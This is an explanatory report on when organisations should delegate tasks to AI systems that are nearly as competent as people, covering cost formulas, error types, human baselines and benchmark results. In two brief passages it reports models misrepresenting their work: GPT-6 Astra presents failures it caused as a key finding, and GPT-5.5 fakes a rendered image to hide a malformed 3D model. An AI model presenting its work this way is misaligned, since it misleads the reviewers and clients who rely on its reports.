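# Delegating Tasks to AI Systems That Are Nearly as Good as People

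## What it means to hand a task to a nearly competent system

Many organisations now let AI systems make decisions or produce work that people used to handle. They often know that the system errs more often than a good employee would. Approving card payments is one of the older and more familiar examples.

When a shopper taps a card at a till, the bank that issued the card has a fraction of a second to approve or decline the payment, and it leaves the decision to software. The software uses the amount, the shop, the place and the card's recent history to score how closely the payment resembles fraud, and declines the payment if the score is too high. Nobody at the bank reviews the decision. Sometimes the software wrongly approves a thief's purchase or declines a genuine payment, such as a restaurant bill for a customer on holiday.

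A fraud investigator with ten minutes and a telephone would probably judge more of these payments correctly. Banks use the software anyway, for three reasons that apply in most cases of delegation. The software costs very little per payment. It is available at any hour, even on the busiest shopping day of the year. And the bank and the customer can bear most of its errors, since the customer can use another card or ring the bank, and the bank can refund stolen money.

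### Why a less accurate system can be the better choice

A machine can cost far less to run than a person costs to employ. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of multiplying two four-digit numbers, which takes an average person about a minute. A smartphone does about 500 billion of these multiplications in that minute, and the electricity costs about 5,000 times less than the person's wage. Few office tasks offer such a clear saving, because someone has to check the output and mistakes cost money.

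An organisation therefore needs to compare total costs. Suppose a clerk costs $2 of paid time per case and gets 2 cases in 100 wrong, while a system costs 2 cents per case and gets 4 in 100 wrong. If a mistake costs $20 to put right, the clerk costs $2.40 a case in total and the system 82 cents, so the system is much cheaper even though it makes twice as many mistakes. If a mistake costs $200, the clerk is cheaper, at $6.00 a case compared with $8.02 for the system. The two cost the same when a mistake costs $99.

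That sum is only as good as what goes into it. It leaves out mistakes that nobody notices, and it leaves out costs that land on somebody else. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Sara Brown interviewed for *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, gives self-checkout as an example: shoppers spend their own time ringing up and bagging their groceries, and the shop's accounts do not show it. (Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's term for automation that replaces workers while raising productivity little is so-so automation.)

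The alternative to the system needs to be assessed just as carefully. The clerk in the example is a competent worker on an ordinary day, but the real alternative may be a tired worker at the end of a double shift, a three-week wait, or no service at all. A translation program that garbles one sentence in thirty is a poor substitute for a professional interpreter, but it looks rather good on a night ward that has none. Comparing a system with the existing service can also mislead, because an organisation that has already cut its staff can make almost any system look good this way.

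### The terms

Several terms recur from here on, and most of them fit the card payment.

- Near-human competence is performance on a given task close to, but not reliably equal to, that of the people who normally do it. A program that sends 93 customer emails in 100 to the right department, where experienced staff manage 96, has it. The term describes a system on one task; the same system may beat specialists at another task and trail a trainee at a third.
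- Delegation means letting a system produce the decision or the work, with or without a person checking it. The bank delegates when software declines a payment, and so does a manager who has a model draft a reply and then reads it before sending.
- The human baseline is the measured performance of the people, or of the absence of anyone, that the system would replace. For a helpline that closes at six, the baseline at midnight is an unanswered call.
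- A false positive occurs when the system flags a case that should have passed, such as an honest customer's payment.
- A false negative occurs when the system passes a case that it should have flagged, such as a thief's purchase.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that really have the feature in question. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the base rate of fraud is 0.1%.
- The threshold is the score above which a system flags, declines or passes on a case. A bank that lowers it from 90 to 80 stops more thieves and also turns away more honest customers.

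The base rate misleads people more than the rest. If 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, software that catches 90 of them and wrongly declines 1% of the honest payments classifies about 99% of payments correctly. But 1% of the 99,900 honest payments is 999, so about eleven in every twelve declined payments are honest. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrongly declined payment does, which the accuracy figure does not measure.

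### From cheque readers to language models

Machines took over small clerical judgements decades ago. In the late 1950s American banks began printing account numbers on cheques in magnetic ink, using characters that a machine could easily tell apart, so reading them required little judgement. Post offices had less control over how people addressed envelopes. In 1965 the US Post Office began using a machine that read printed addresses, but machines that could read handwriting took much longer to arrive.

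In the 1990s Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T built a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to read the amounts on cheques. They wrote in 1998 that banks considered such a reader economically viable once it could read half the cheques with less than 1% error, with human operators handling the rest. The machine could therefore be useful without matching a clerk on all cheques, provided it made few mistakes on the ones it read and could identify which ones to leave to a person.

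In 1992, HNC Software released Falcon, which used the same kind of program, a neural network, to score card payments for fraud. Mistakes are harder to detect in this task. Anyone can check a misread digit by looking at the cheque, but a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later.

Telephone menus spread over roughly the same years and required much less of the machine, because the caller did the sorting. Acemoglu told Brown that callers often have to wait, or press the right sequence of numbers, before they reach a person who can solve their problem. Acemoglu thinks these services cut costs somewhat, but their low quality limits the saving.

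All of these systems did one narrow task that engineers had specified in advance. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can respond to instructions in ordinary words, removed that limit. They reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022. An office can now tell a model to answer a complaint politely and offer a refund if the policy allows one. No engineer has to build anything for that task, so trying out delegation takes almost no effort. But the instruction leaves out much of what counts as a good reply. A digit is either right or wrong, but errors in a reply can be harder to spot or agree on. A busy reader may miss that a fluent, courteous reply misstates the refund policy, and two managers may disagree about whether a clumsy but accurate one counts as an error.

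### How common it is

Surveys from 2026 differ widely on AI use, mostly because they count different things. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share answering yes stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. It had reached 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

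Large firms use AI much more than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four. Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", a narrower question. In October 2026, following an executive order, it also replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which may affect later figures.

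Surveys of workers show higher AI use than surveys of firms. A Gallup poll in August 2026 found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. In finance, the daily share was 29%. Part of the gap with the Census figure arises because the Census gives a three-person shop the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26, reports an adoption rate of 18%, which rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Some workers also use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it.

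None of these figures directly measures delegation. A person who asks a model for a draft and then rewrites it is using AI as an aid, whereas a bank that lets software decline payments has no person involved in each decision. The surveys suggest that using AI as an aid is much more common among firms and workers who report using AI. In a summary of the same Census research, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 66% of firms using AI used it solely to help people with tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had done so for only a small number. About one business in ten responded to the survey, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

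Workers' own accounts largely agree. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common work tasks. Of these adults, 20% said AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, reported by 7.1% of respondents. In most cases, though, AI assisted with only part of a task.

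Workers used 66% of the output unchanged or with only minor edits, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%. Light editing may mean that the output was good or that the worker barely looked at it, and Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality. A worker who passes on nearly everything a model produces is nominally using it as an aid, but may be contributing little beyond approval.

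Records of actual use have a similar limitation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classed 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai service in November 2025 as augmented, meaning the user and the model worked on the task together, and 45% as automated. Anthropic (2026) found that augmented use had risen slightly further by February. But even in an automated conversation, a person makes the request and receives the result, so the 45% does not measure how much work is done without anyone seeing it.

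The surveys are weakest on cases that no person handles. A bank that scores a hundred million payments for fraud and a florist that drafts one advertisement each count as one business that used AI. The bank's employees may never use the fraud software, so they would have no reason to mention it to a pollster. Because the surveys count firms, workers and tasks rather than decisions, they don't measure how many decisions organisations now make without a person.

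### What the person was doing besides deciding

The safety question is what an organisation, and the people it deals with, lose when a cheap, tireless and fallible system takes over a judgement that a person used to make. If the person only supplied answers, comparing total costs is enough to decide whether to hand over the task. But people often do more. A claims clerk who sees the same odd invoice three times in a morning can tell a manager. A clerk can also refuse an instruction that looks unlawful, call an applicant whose form makes no sense, and explain a rejection to the person it hurts. Job descriptions tend to leave these things out, so a test that compares the system's answers with the clerk's will miss them too.

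Some of what is lost when software takes over a task from a person is not worth keeping. The discretion that lets a clerk help a confused applicant also lets the clerk favour a friend or act on a prejudice, and people at the end of a shift make mistakes that software does not. The value of discretion has to be judged task by task, and for reading postcodes it is close to nothing.

Software can also repeat a mistake much faster than a person can. A clerk who misunderstands a rule can mishandle perhaps a few dozen cases in a day, and the colleague at the next desk may not share the mistake. Software with the same misunderstanding applies it to every case that fits until somebody notices, and the organisation may have moved the people most likely to notice to other work. Two offices with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how long any one error goes on.

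## Measuring the system against the people who do the task now

Before delegating a task to an AI system, an organisation needs to know how often the system and its own staff make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose a housing association's tenants report repairs by text message. Staff mark each message as an emergency, which sends an engineer out that day, or as routine, which puts the job in a queue. The association wants to know whether a language model could do the sorting.

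### Deciding what counts as a pass

The association must first specify exactly what the system will do. "Handling repair requests" could include asking the tenant for details, remembering that the same boiler failed last week, and booking the visit. A test of how well the system sorts requests doesn't measure any of these. The association should also decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the system's output, because fluent answers tempt people to lower the standard.

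Partial credit can make a system look closer to usable than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of the research group Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by Epoch's standards for its own employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that spoils the experiment no matter how many other requirements the work meets. It set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

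In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, and none met the employee standard. Hong and colleagues had already removed chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. The useful definition of a pass is therefore a complete result that the organisation would use as it stands.

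### Choosing the human baseline

The association's baseline is whoever the model would replace. By day that is a typical dispatcher, who is fresh for some hours and tired for others. At night it is nobody, as with the helpline that closes at six, because messages wait until morning. The same model could therefore fail the daytime comparison and easily pass the night-time one. The best dispatcher is a fair baseline only if that person would take the cases, for example if the association kept its most difficult messages for one specialist.

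Old records of the staff's ordinary work are a good source for their error rate, because people tend to take more care than usual when they know they are being tested. The time stamps also show whether accuracy falls late in a shift.

Published human baselines can come from very few people. SimpleBench, a set of just over 200 common-sense and trick questions, has an average human score of 83.7% from nine participants. Its makers once presented this as a human win over Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%, but have since struck out the claim. If one of the nine people had scored 17 points lower, the human average would have fallen below the model's score.

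Testing a larger group is less useful if nobody records who was in it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) draws on answers that 189 people aged 19 to 78 gave to an earlier set of test questions, but the data contain nothing about individuals, so the researchers could not compare different kinds of people. The association should record each dispatcher's experience and the hour of each decision, so that it isn't left with only an average that doesn't describe any dispatcher on the rota.

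### Collecting the cases and judging them blind

The test messages should be drawn at random from a full year of real ones, so that they include winter heating failures, misspelt messages, messages that consist of one blurred photograph, and messages that report a dripping tap and mention a smell of gas in passing. Examples that staff pick by hand tend to be clearer. Scores on public tests are no substitute for testing on real messages. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* points out that mathematics makes up 41% of that exam, a well-known collection of very hard academic questions, and advises people to devise tests from the work they need done. Whoever sets up the system should not see the test messages beforehand, because it is easy to adjust instructions to fit a known set.

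Judges should then decide the right label for each message without knowing what the system or the staff chose. If the task is writing replies, someone should remove any signs of who wrote each one and mix the system's replies with the staff's before judging. Otherwise, dispatchers who fear for their jobs may mark the system harshly, and a manager who has already paid for it may mark it generously.

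### Comparing kinds of error

Suppose the sample has 1,000 messages, 10 of them about real emergencies. The association tests two systems and checks its staff's decisions on the same messages. A wasted emergency visit costs $100, and a missed emergency costs $5,000 on average in damage and compensation.

| | Staff | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies marked routine (false negatives) | 2 | 1 | 8 |
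| Routine jobs marked emergency (false positives) | 28 | 49 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Cost of errors | $12,800 | $9,900 | $44,200 |

Systems A and B are equally accurate, but B's errors do more than four times as much harm because it misses most of the emergencies. System A makes more errors than the staff but does less harm. A program that marked every message as routine would be 99% accurate, which is better than A, B or the staff, but it would miss all ten emergencies.

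Ten emergencies are too few to estimate the miss rate with any confidence, but the association can still learn a lot by reading the messages that were missed. For example, the staff may overlook emergencies in long, rambling messages, while the system overlooks them in messages written in broken English. The system's errors would then fall on a particular group of tenants.

### When the experts disagree

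The example so far assumes that the judges know the right answer. Judges often disagree about it, and this limits what a comparison with the system can show.

Suppose each message does have a right label, and two dispatchers each find it 90% of the time, with their errors unrelated. They agree on 82% of messages, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If the association then scores a perfect system against one dispatcher's labels, the system will agree with 90% of them. A careless report would call this a 10% error rate, although all of the errors are the dispatcher's. A score of 82% on this test would mean that the system is as good as the other dispatcher. A score of 95% would suggest that the system has learned the first dispatcher's mistakes, as it might if it had been trained on that person's past decisions.

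Raw agreement is also misleadingly high for everyone when one label is rare. If two dispatchers each mark 20 of 1,000 messages as emergencies, but only 10 of those messages are the same, they still agree on 98% of messages. Two people marking 20 messages each at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

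The association should have at least two people judge the same cases separately, before anyone looks at the system's answers, and then go through the disagreements. Some will be slips. Others will come from a vague rule, such as one that leaves unclear whether a broken boiler is an emergency when there is a newborn in the flat. A manager can clarify the rule in writing, and the judges can label those messages again. The remaining disagreements will be real differences of opinion. For these, the association should accept either label and report the results separately, because leaving the messages out would make the test easier than the job. Sometimes what happens later shows which label was right, as when an engineer finds the leak. That evidence is better than anyone's opinion, but the association will have it only for homes that somebody visited.

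Even an answer key written by specialists can be wrong, in which case a system loses marks for correct answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The exam's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), cites an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse that judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

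### Short written tasks: acceptable about 70% of the time

Three large studies show how much the result depends on these choices. The most favourable to AI is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation and selected tasks where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 wrote short examples of each task with all the necessary information, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to an example, without being told that the answers came from AI. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings.

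Raters scored answers from 1, for one that had to be redone from scratch, to 9, for one better than an average worker's. A 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models of the second quarter of 2024 reached that level roughly 60% of the time, and those of the third quarter of 2025 more than 70%. The rate also varied by occupation. Across all the models, old and new, it was 49.8% for legal work and 63.9% for office and administrative support.

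Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, AI systems will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, or 85% to 96% if the answer has to match an average worker's. They consider these figures an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. An earlier version, released in April, covered just over 3,000 tasks and projected 80% to 95% by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). The July range is higher, but much of the difference comes from projecting a year further ahead.

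The raters saw only AI answers, so the study does not show how often they would have accepted a colleague's, which makes it hard to judge whether AI is nearly as good as people. An AI pass rate of 70% would be close to the human rate if raters passed 75% of colleagues' work, but well below it if they passed 95%. The totals also work out to roughly one rater per example, too few to show how often raters would have disagreed. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates do not imply that the same share of tasks "can or should be automated today". A major reason is that in a real office somebody has to find the information that the researchers put into each example.

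### Easy questions: right once, or right every time

A system that handles thousands of messages needs to be right repeatedly, and trying each question once does not test that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The original question in each family had to be simple, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

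The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeated try, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Each of the five got every question right at least once in four tries, so they did not lack the ability. Scores fell much further for weaker models. One solved nearly all the questions at least once but only 18.6% of the families consistently.

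Because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already got wrong, 85.8% doesn't show how often a leading model answers easy questions correctly in general. A prospective user can learn more from which questions the models failed. Questions that depend on seeing something in a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on these than on text questions. The housing association could reasonably trust a model more with a tenant's written description of the damp than with a photograph of it.

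### Whole projects: from 2.5% to 41.3%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on complete jobs. The researchers gathered 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, mostly by buying past work from freelancers. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's work passes if a reasonable client would accept it and it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that the answers do not leak into the models' training data.

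In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An organisation that tested AI on this sort of work in late 2025 and decided not to use it would be relying on a badly outdated result.

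Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The same model with fewer tools would probably have scored lower, so an organisation should test a system in the setup it will run in.

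Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. When almost every project failed, this was only weak evidence that their marking was reliable, because two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. With a pass rate of 41%, random marking would produce agreement only about half the time, so 94% agreement would be strong evidence.

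Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched the human one. On newer models it was far too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where people passed 8.3%, although it still put the models in roughly the right order. In one project GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to find that out, and AI judges are weak at operating such software for the same reason that AI workers are. (OpenAI's GDPval, a test built on professional tasks, had a milder form of the problem: its automated grader agreed with experts about five points less often than they agreed with each other.)

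### Why the three results differ

| | Mertens and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues | Mazeika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Short written answer, all information supplied | Question that people find easy | Whole freelance project |
| Pass | Usable without edits | Right on every variant, every time | As good as the professional's work |
| Human baseline | The rater's own idea of a worker | People in general | One professional's finished job |
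| Leading result | Over 70%, late 2025 | 92.4%, November 2026 | 41.3%, November 2026 |

The percentages are hardly comparable. Mertens and colleagues excluded tasks that require opening files or going back and forth with other people, and most freelance projects consist mainly of work on files. The newest models they tested are also more than a year older than Fable 5.2. The freelance baseline is unusually demanding because the professional's version counts as a success by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of that version too, so the true human score on that test is below 100%, but nobody has measured how far below.

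The length of a job is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Murray reports that in the MIT study, AI's success rate was only six or seven points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. On the freelance projects, success did not fall with length. A manager who delegates the five-minute jobs and keeps the five-hour ones may therefore be using the wrong criterion.

Like the MIT tasks, sorting repair messages is short and self-contained, but the association needs the consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured. It can use their method with little extra work by rewording each test message three ways and running every version several times. If the system labels "I can smell gas in the kitchen" an emergency and "kitchen smells gassy again" routine, the accuracy measured in a single run was an overestimate.

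## Working out what the system saves in money and time

Once the housing association knows how often a system's work is good enough to use, it can estimate what the system would save. Suppose an officer takes 30 minutes to answer a tenant's complaint. A model drafts a reply in one minute, and the officer needs nine minutes to check the draft against the tenant's file. If the draft is good, the reply takes 10 minutes in total. If it is bad, the officer writes the reply from scratch, and the total is 40 minutes.

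### Trying once, checking, and redoing the failures

Let M be the time the model takes, R the time a person takes to review its output, and H the time a person takes to do the task alone. Let w be the success rate, the share of outputs that pass the review. Every case takes M and R. The failures, a share of 1 − w, also take the full H. The average time per case is therefore:

M + R + (1 − w)H

This is less than H only when wH is greater than M + R, so the system saves time only if:

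w > (M + R) / H

For the complaints, the minimum success rate is 10/30, or one third. If 70% of drafts are good, the average reply takes 19 minutes. If only 20% are good, it takes 34 minutes, and the officer would be better off without the model.

Even a perfect system saves no time on some easy tasks if someone checks every output. A dispatcher needs about a minute to read a repair message and label it, and checking the system's label means reading the same message, so R is about as long as H. To save time, the association would have to leave most labels unchecked and accept the errors that nobody catches. A system can more easily save time on work that is slow to do and quick to check. If finding the invoice that matches a payment takes a person an hour, and the model's search and the check take a minute each, the system saves time even if it succeeds only once in twenty tries.

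### GDPval: from 90 times as fast to 1.12 times

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *GDPval* to estimate savings on professional work. The OpenAI researchers picked 44 occupations done mostly on computers, in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with 14 years' experience on average wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. For 220 of these, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and by the professional, and judged which was better. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

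On the 220 tasks, the professional took 404 minutes on average, at a wage cost of $361. A review took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, taking about four and a half minutes per task, and its success rate was 39%. The average time with GPT-5 is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as the professional alone.

| Model | Success rate | Speed, ignoring review | Speed with review and redoing | Cost advantage with review and redoing |
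|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× |

GPT-4o is the fastest model, taking little more than a minute per task, but it saves the least. So much of its work fails that the average task takes 464 minutes, an hour longer than without the model. With these review times, a model has to succeed on about 28% of tasks before it saves any time, and o4-mini barely reaches that rate.

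A person could also ask the model again after each failure. If every try has the same chance of success, the average number of tries is 1/w and the average time is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 the average is 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as the professional. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the speedup, since people reword their requests after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. It could also overstate the speedup. If GPT-5 could only ever do the same 39% of tasks, a second try after a failure would waste another 114 minutes.

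### What counts as a failure

The paper defines success as beating an experienced professional, a higher standard than most colleagues have to meet. To find out how bad the losing work was, Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the experts judged GPT-5's work to be better after all. The remaining ratings, nearly half, were for work that was usable but weaker than the professional's.

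An office that accepts anything usable would therefore redo only about 18% of GPT-5's work (29% of the 61% that did not win). The average time falls to 185 minutes, making GPT-5 2.2 times as fast as the professional. Lowering the standard makes more difference than replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.

About 3% of the losing outputs, or nearly 2% of all outputs, were catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. The formula treats each catastrophic output as one more job to redo, which is correct only if the reviewer catches it.

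Two of the estimate's other weaknesses make the model look worse than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues priced the professionals' time at the median wage for the occupation, although such experienced people probably cost more. They also left out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a human's work.

Other choices make GPT-5 look better. Each request contained everything the model needed, but the formula leaves out the time someone spent writing the request. If that took half an hour, GPT-5's advantage would shrink from 1.12 to 1.04. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where in the files to find the data. The tasks also excluded work that depends on a company's own software or on talking to other people.

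The estimate also understates the time spent redoing failed tasks, because it multiplies the overall failure rate by the average task length, even though the models failed more often on longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and half take 700, and a model succeeds on 60% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. Its overall success rate is 40% and the average task takes 400 minutes, so the estimated time for redoing failures is 240 minutes per task. The true figure is 300 minutes, because most of the failed tasks are long ones.

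### With a success rate of 84.9%

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and scores on the test have risen a great deal since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives that model, released in April 2026, a score of 84.9%. The score counts ties as well as wins, a looser standard than the paper's definition but a more sensible one here, since work as good as a professional's does not need redoing. (OpenAI's results for the later GPT-6 Astra leave GDPval out.)

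With 84.9% in the formula and GPT-5's figures for everything else, the average task takes 175 minutes and costs $141. The professional takes 2.3 times as long and costs 2.6 times as much, so this is a real saving, which GPT-5 did not offer. But review takes 109 of the 175 minutes. Even a model that never failed would be only 3.6 times as fast as the professional, so further savings have to come mainly from shorter reviews or from leaving some work unreviewed. Reviews may also get shorter unintentionally, because people tend to check less carefully when the work is nearly always good.

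The model's own time can also be significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task in simulations of a computer-use test, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This delay matters if a customer is waiting, but it adds little to the wage bill because the person who delegated the task can do something else in the meantime.

A high GDPval score doesn't guarantee savings on messier work. On Epoch AI's own tasks w was zero, because no model met the employee standard in either the study by Hong and colleagues or Hong's follow-up. When w is zero, using a model never saves anything under the formula, which assumes that the person throws away failed work and starts again. Hong and colleagues think failed drafts can still help, although a person has to find and fix each mistake. If F is the time that fixing takes, the average time becomes M + R + (1 − w)F. With GDPval's times and a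 success rate of zero, the model saves time as long as fixing a draft takes less than 72% of the time needed to do the job from scratch. Fixing can take longer than starting again, for example when an early mistake runs through an entire spreadsheet. An organisation can find out whether fixing saves time by timing a few dozen repairs.

### Why partial automation is often cheapest

Although a higher success rate saves a lot, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that paying for a system that almost never fails is often a poor use of money. AI systems improve predictably with more training data, larger models and more computing, but each addition helps less than the one before. Good accuracy can be fairly cheap while near-perfect accuracy costs many times more.

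Suppose a factory pays inspectors $100,000 a year to look at photographs of parts, and can buy systems that differ in the share of photographs they can reliably judge.

| Share the system settles | System's yearly cost | Wages for the rest | Total | Total if systems cost a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $10,000 | $28,000 | $11,800 |
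| 95% | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 | $8,000 |
| 99% | $60,000 | $1,000 | $61,000 | $7,000 |

Going from 80% to 90% costs $8,000 and saves $10,000 in wages. Going on to 95% costs another $12,000 and saves only $5,000, so the factory should stop at 90% and keep people for the remaining photographs. Li and colleagues call this partial automation, and expect it to often be the cheapest arrangement in the long run as well as during a transition.

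Their model also converts accuracy into hours of work, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Choosing between two equally likely labels involves one bit of entropy, while choosing among eight involves three bits and takes people longer. A more accurate system leaves less uncertainty for a person to resolve, and the model treats that reduction as time saved.

Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 US occupations that such software could affect, and surveyed workers and experts about how accurate it would need to be. If each firm developed its own system, automation would be worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Most of the saving would come from partial automation.

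The share of work worth automating rises substantially if many firms split the cost of developing one system. A system that costs $200,000 to build and saves one small factory $15,000 a year would take more than 13 years to recover its cost. If a hundred such factories share it, each pays $2,000 and recovers the money in under two months. Sharing also makes a more accurate system affordable, so firms that adopt one tend to automate all but a small part of the task.

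The 11% is therefore a poor guide to language models, which suppliers already sell to millions of customers. Li and colleagues expect the cost of accuracy to rise in the same way for language models, but they calibrated their cost model only on vision. For a firm that rents a language model, the first improvements can be very cheap. In the GDPval study, better instructions, mostly about checking the layout of documents, raised GPT-5's success rate by five percentage points. At 404 minutes per task, that is worth about 20 minutes on average. Later improvements may require the firm to clean up its records or write down rules that its staff know only from experience.

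### Model prices are falling, but wages dominate the cost

Falling prices change which system is cheapest. If prices fall tenfold, the best choice in the factory's table changes from the 90% system to the 99% system, which still leaves some work for people.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score, but by only 32% a quarter two years later.

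The exact rate at which prices are falling is uncertain. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases its estimate on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, which are not much like office work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that AI companies have been making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the fall.

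An organisation that always buys the newest model may not see its bill fall. The GDPval figures imply that GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per task and GPT-5 about 76 cents. The price of a fixed level of performance fell over that period, but customers who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 paid about eleven times as much per task.

With GPT-5, the average GDPval task costs $307, of which $86 pays for the review, $220 for redoing failures, and 76 cents for the model. If the model were free, the total would fall by only a quarter of one percent. Model prices matter much more where software handles millions of cases without review, as in card payments.

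Integration and testing costs don't fall with model prices either. Someone has to connect the system to the tenants' records, decide what it may change, and repeat the blind test whenever the supplier replaces the model. If this work costs the association $60,000 over three years, it adds $1 to each case at 20,000 cases a year, but $20 at 1,000 cases a year. For a small organisation, this may outweigh everything else in the calculation. New models come out often, and every switch to a cheaper one adds the cost of another test.

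### What shorter waits are worth

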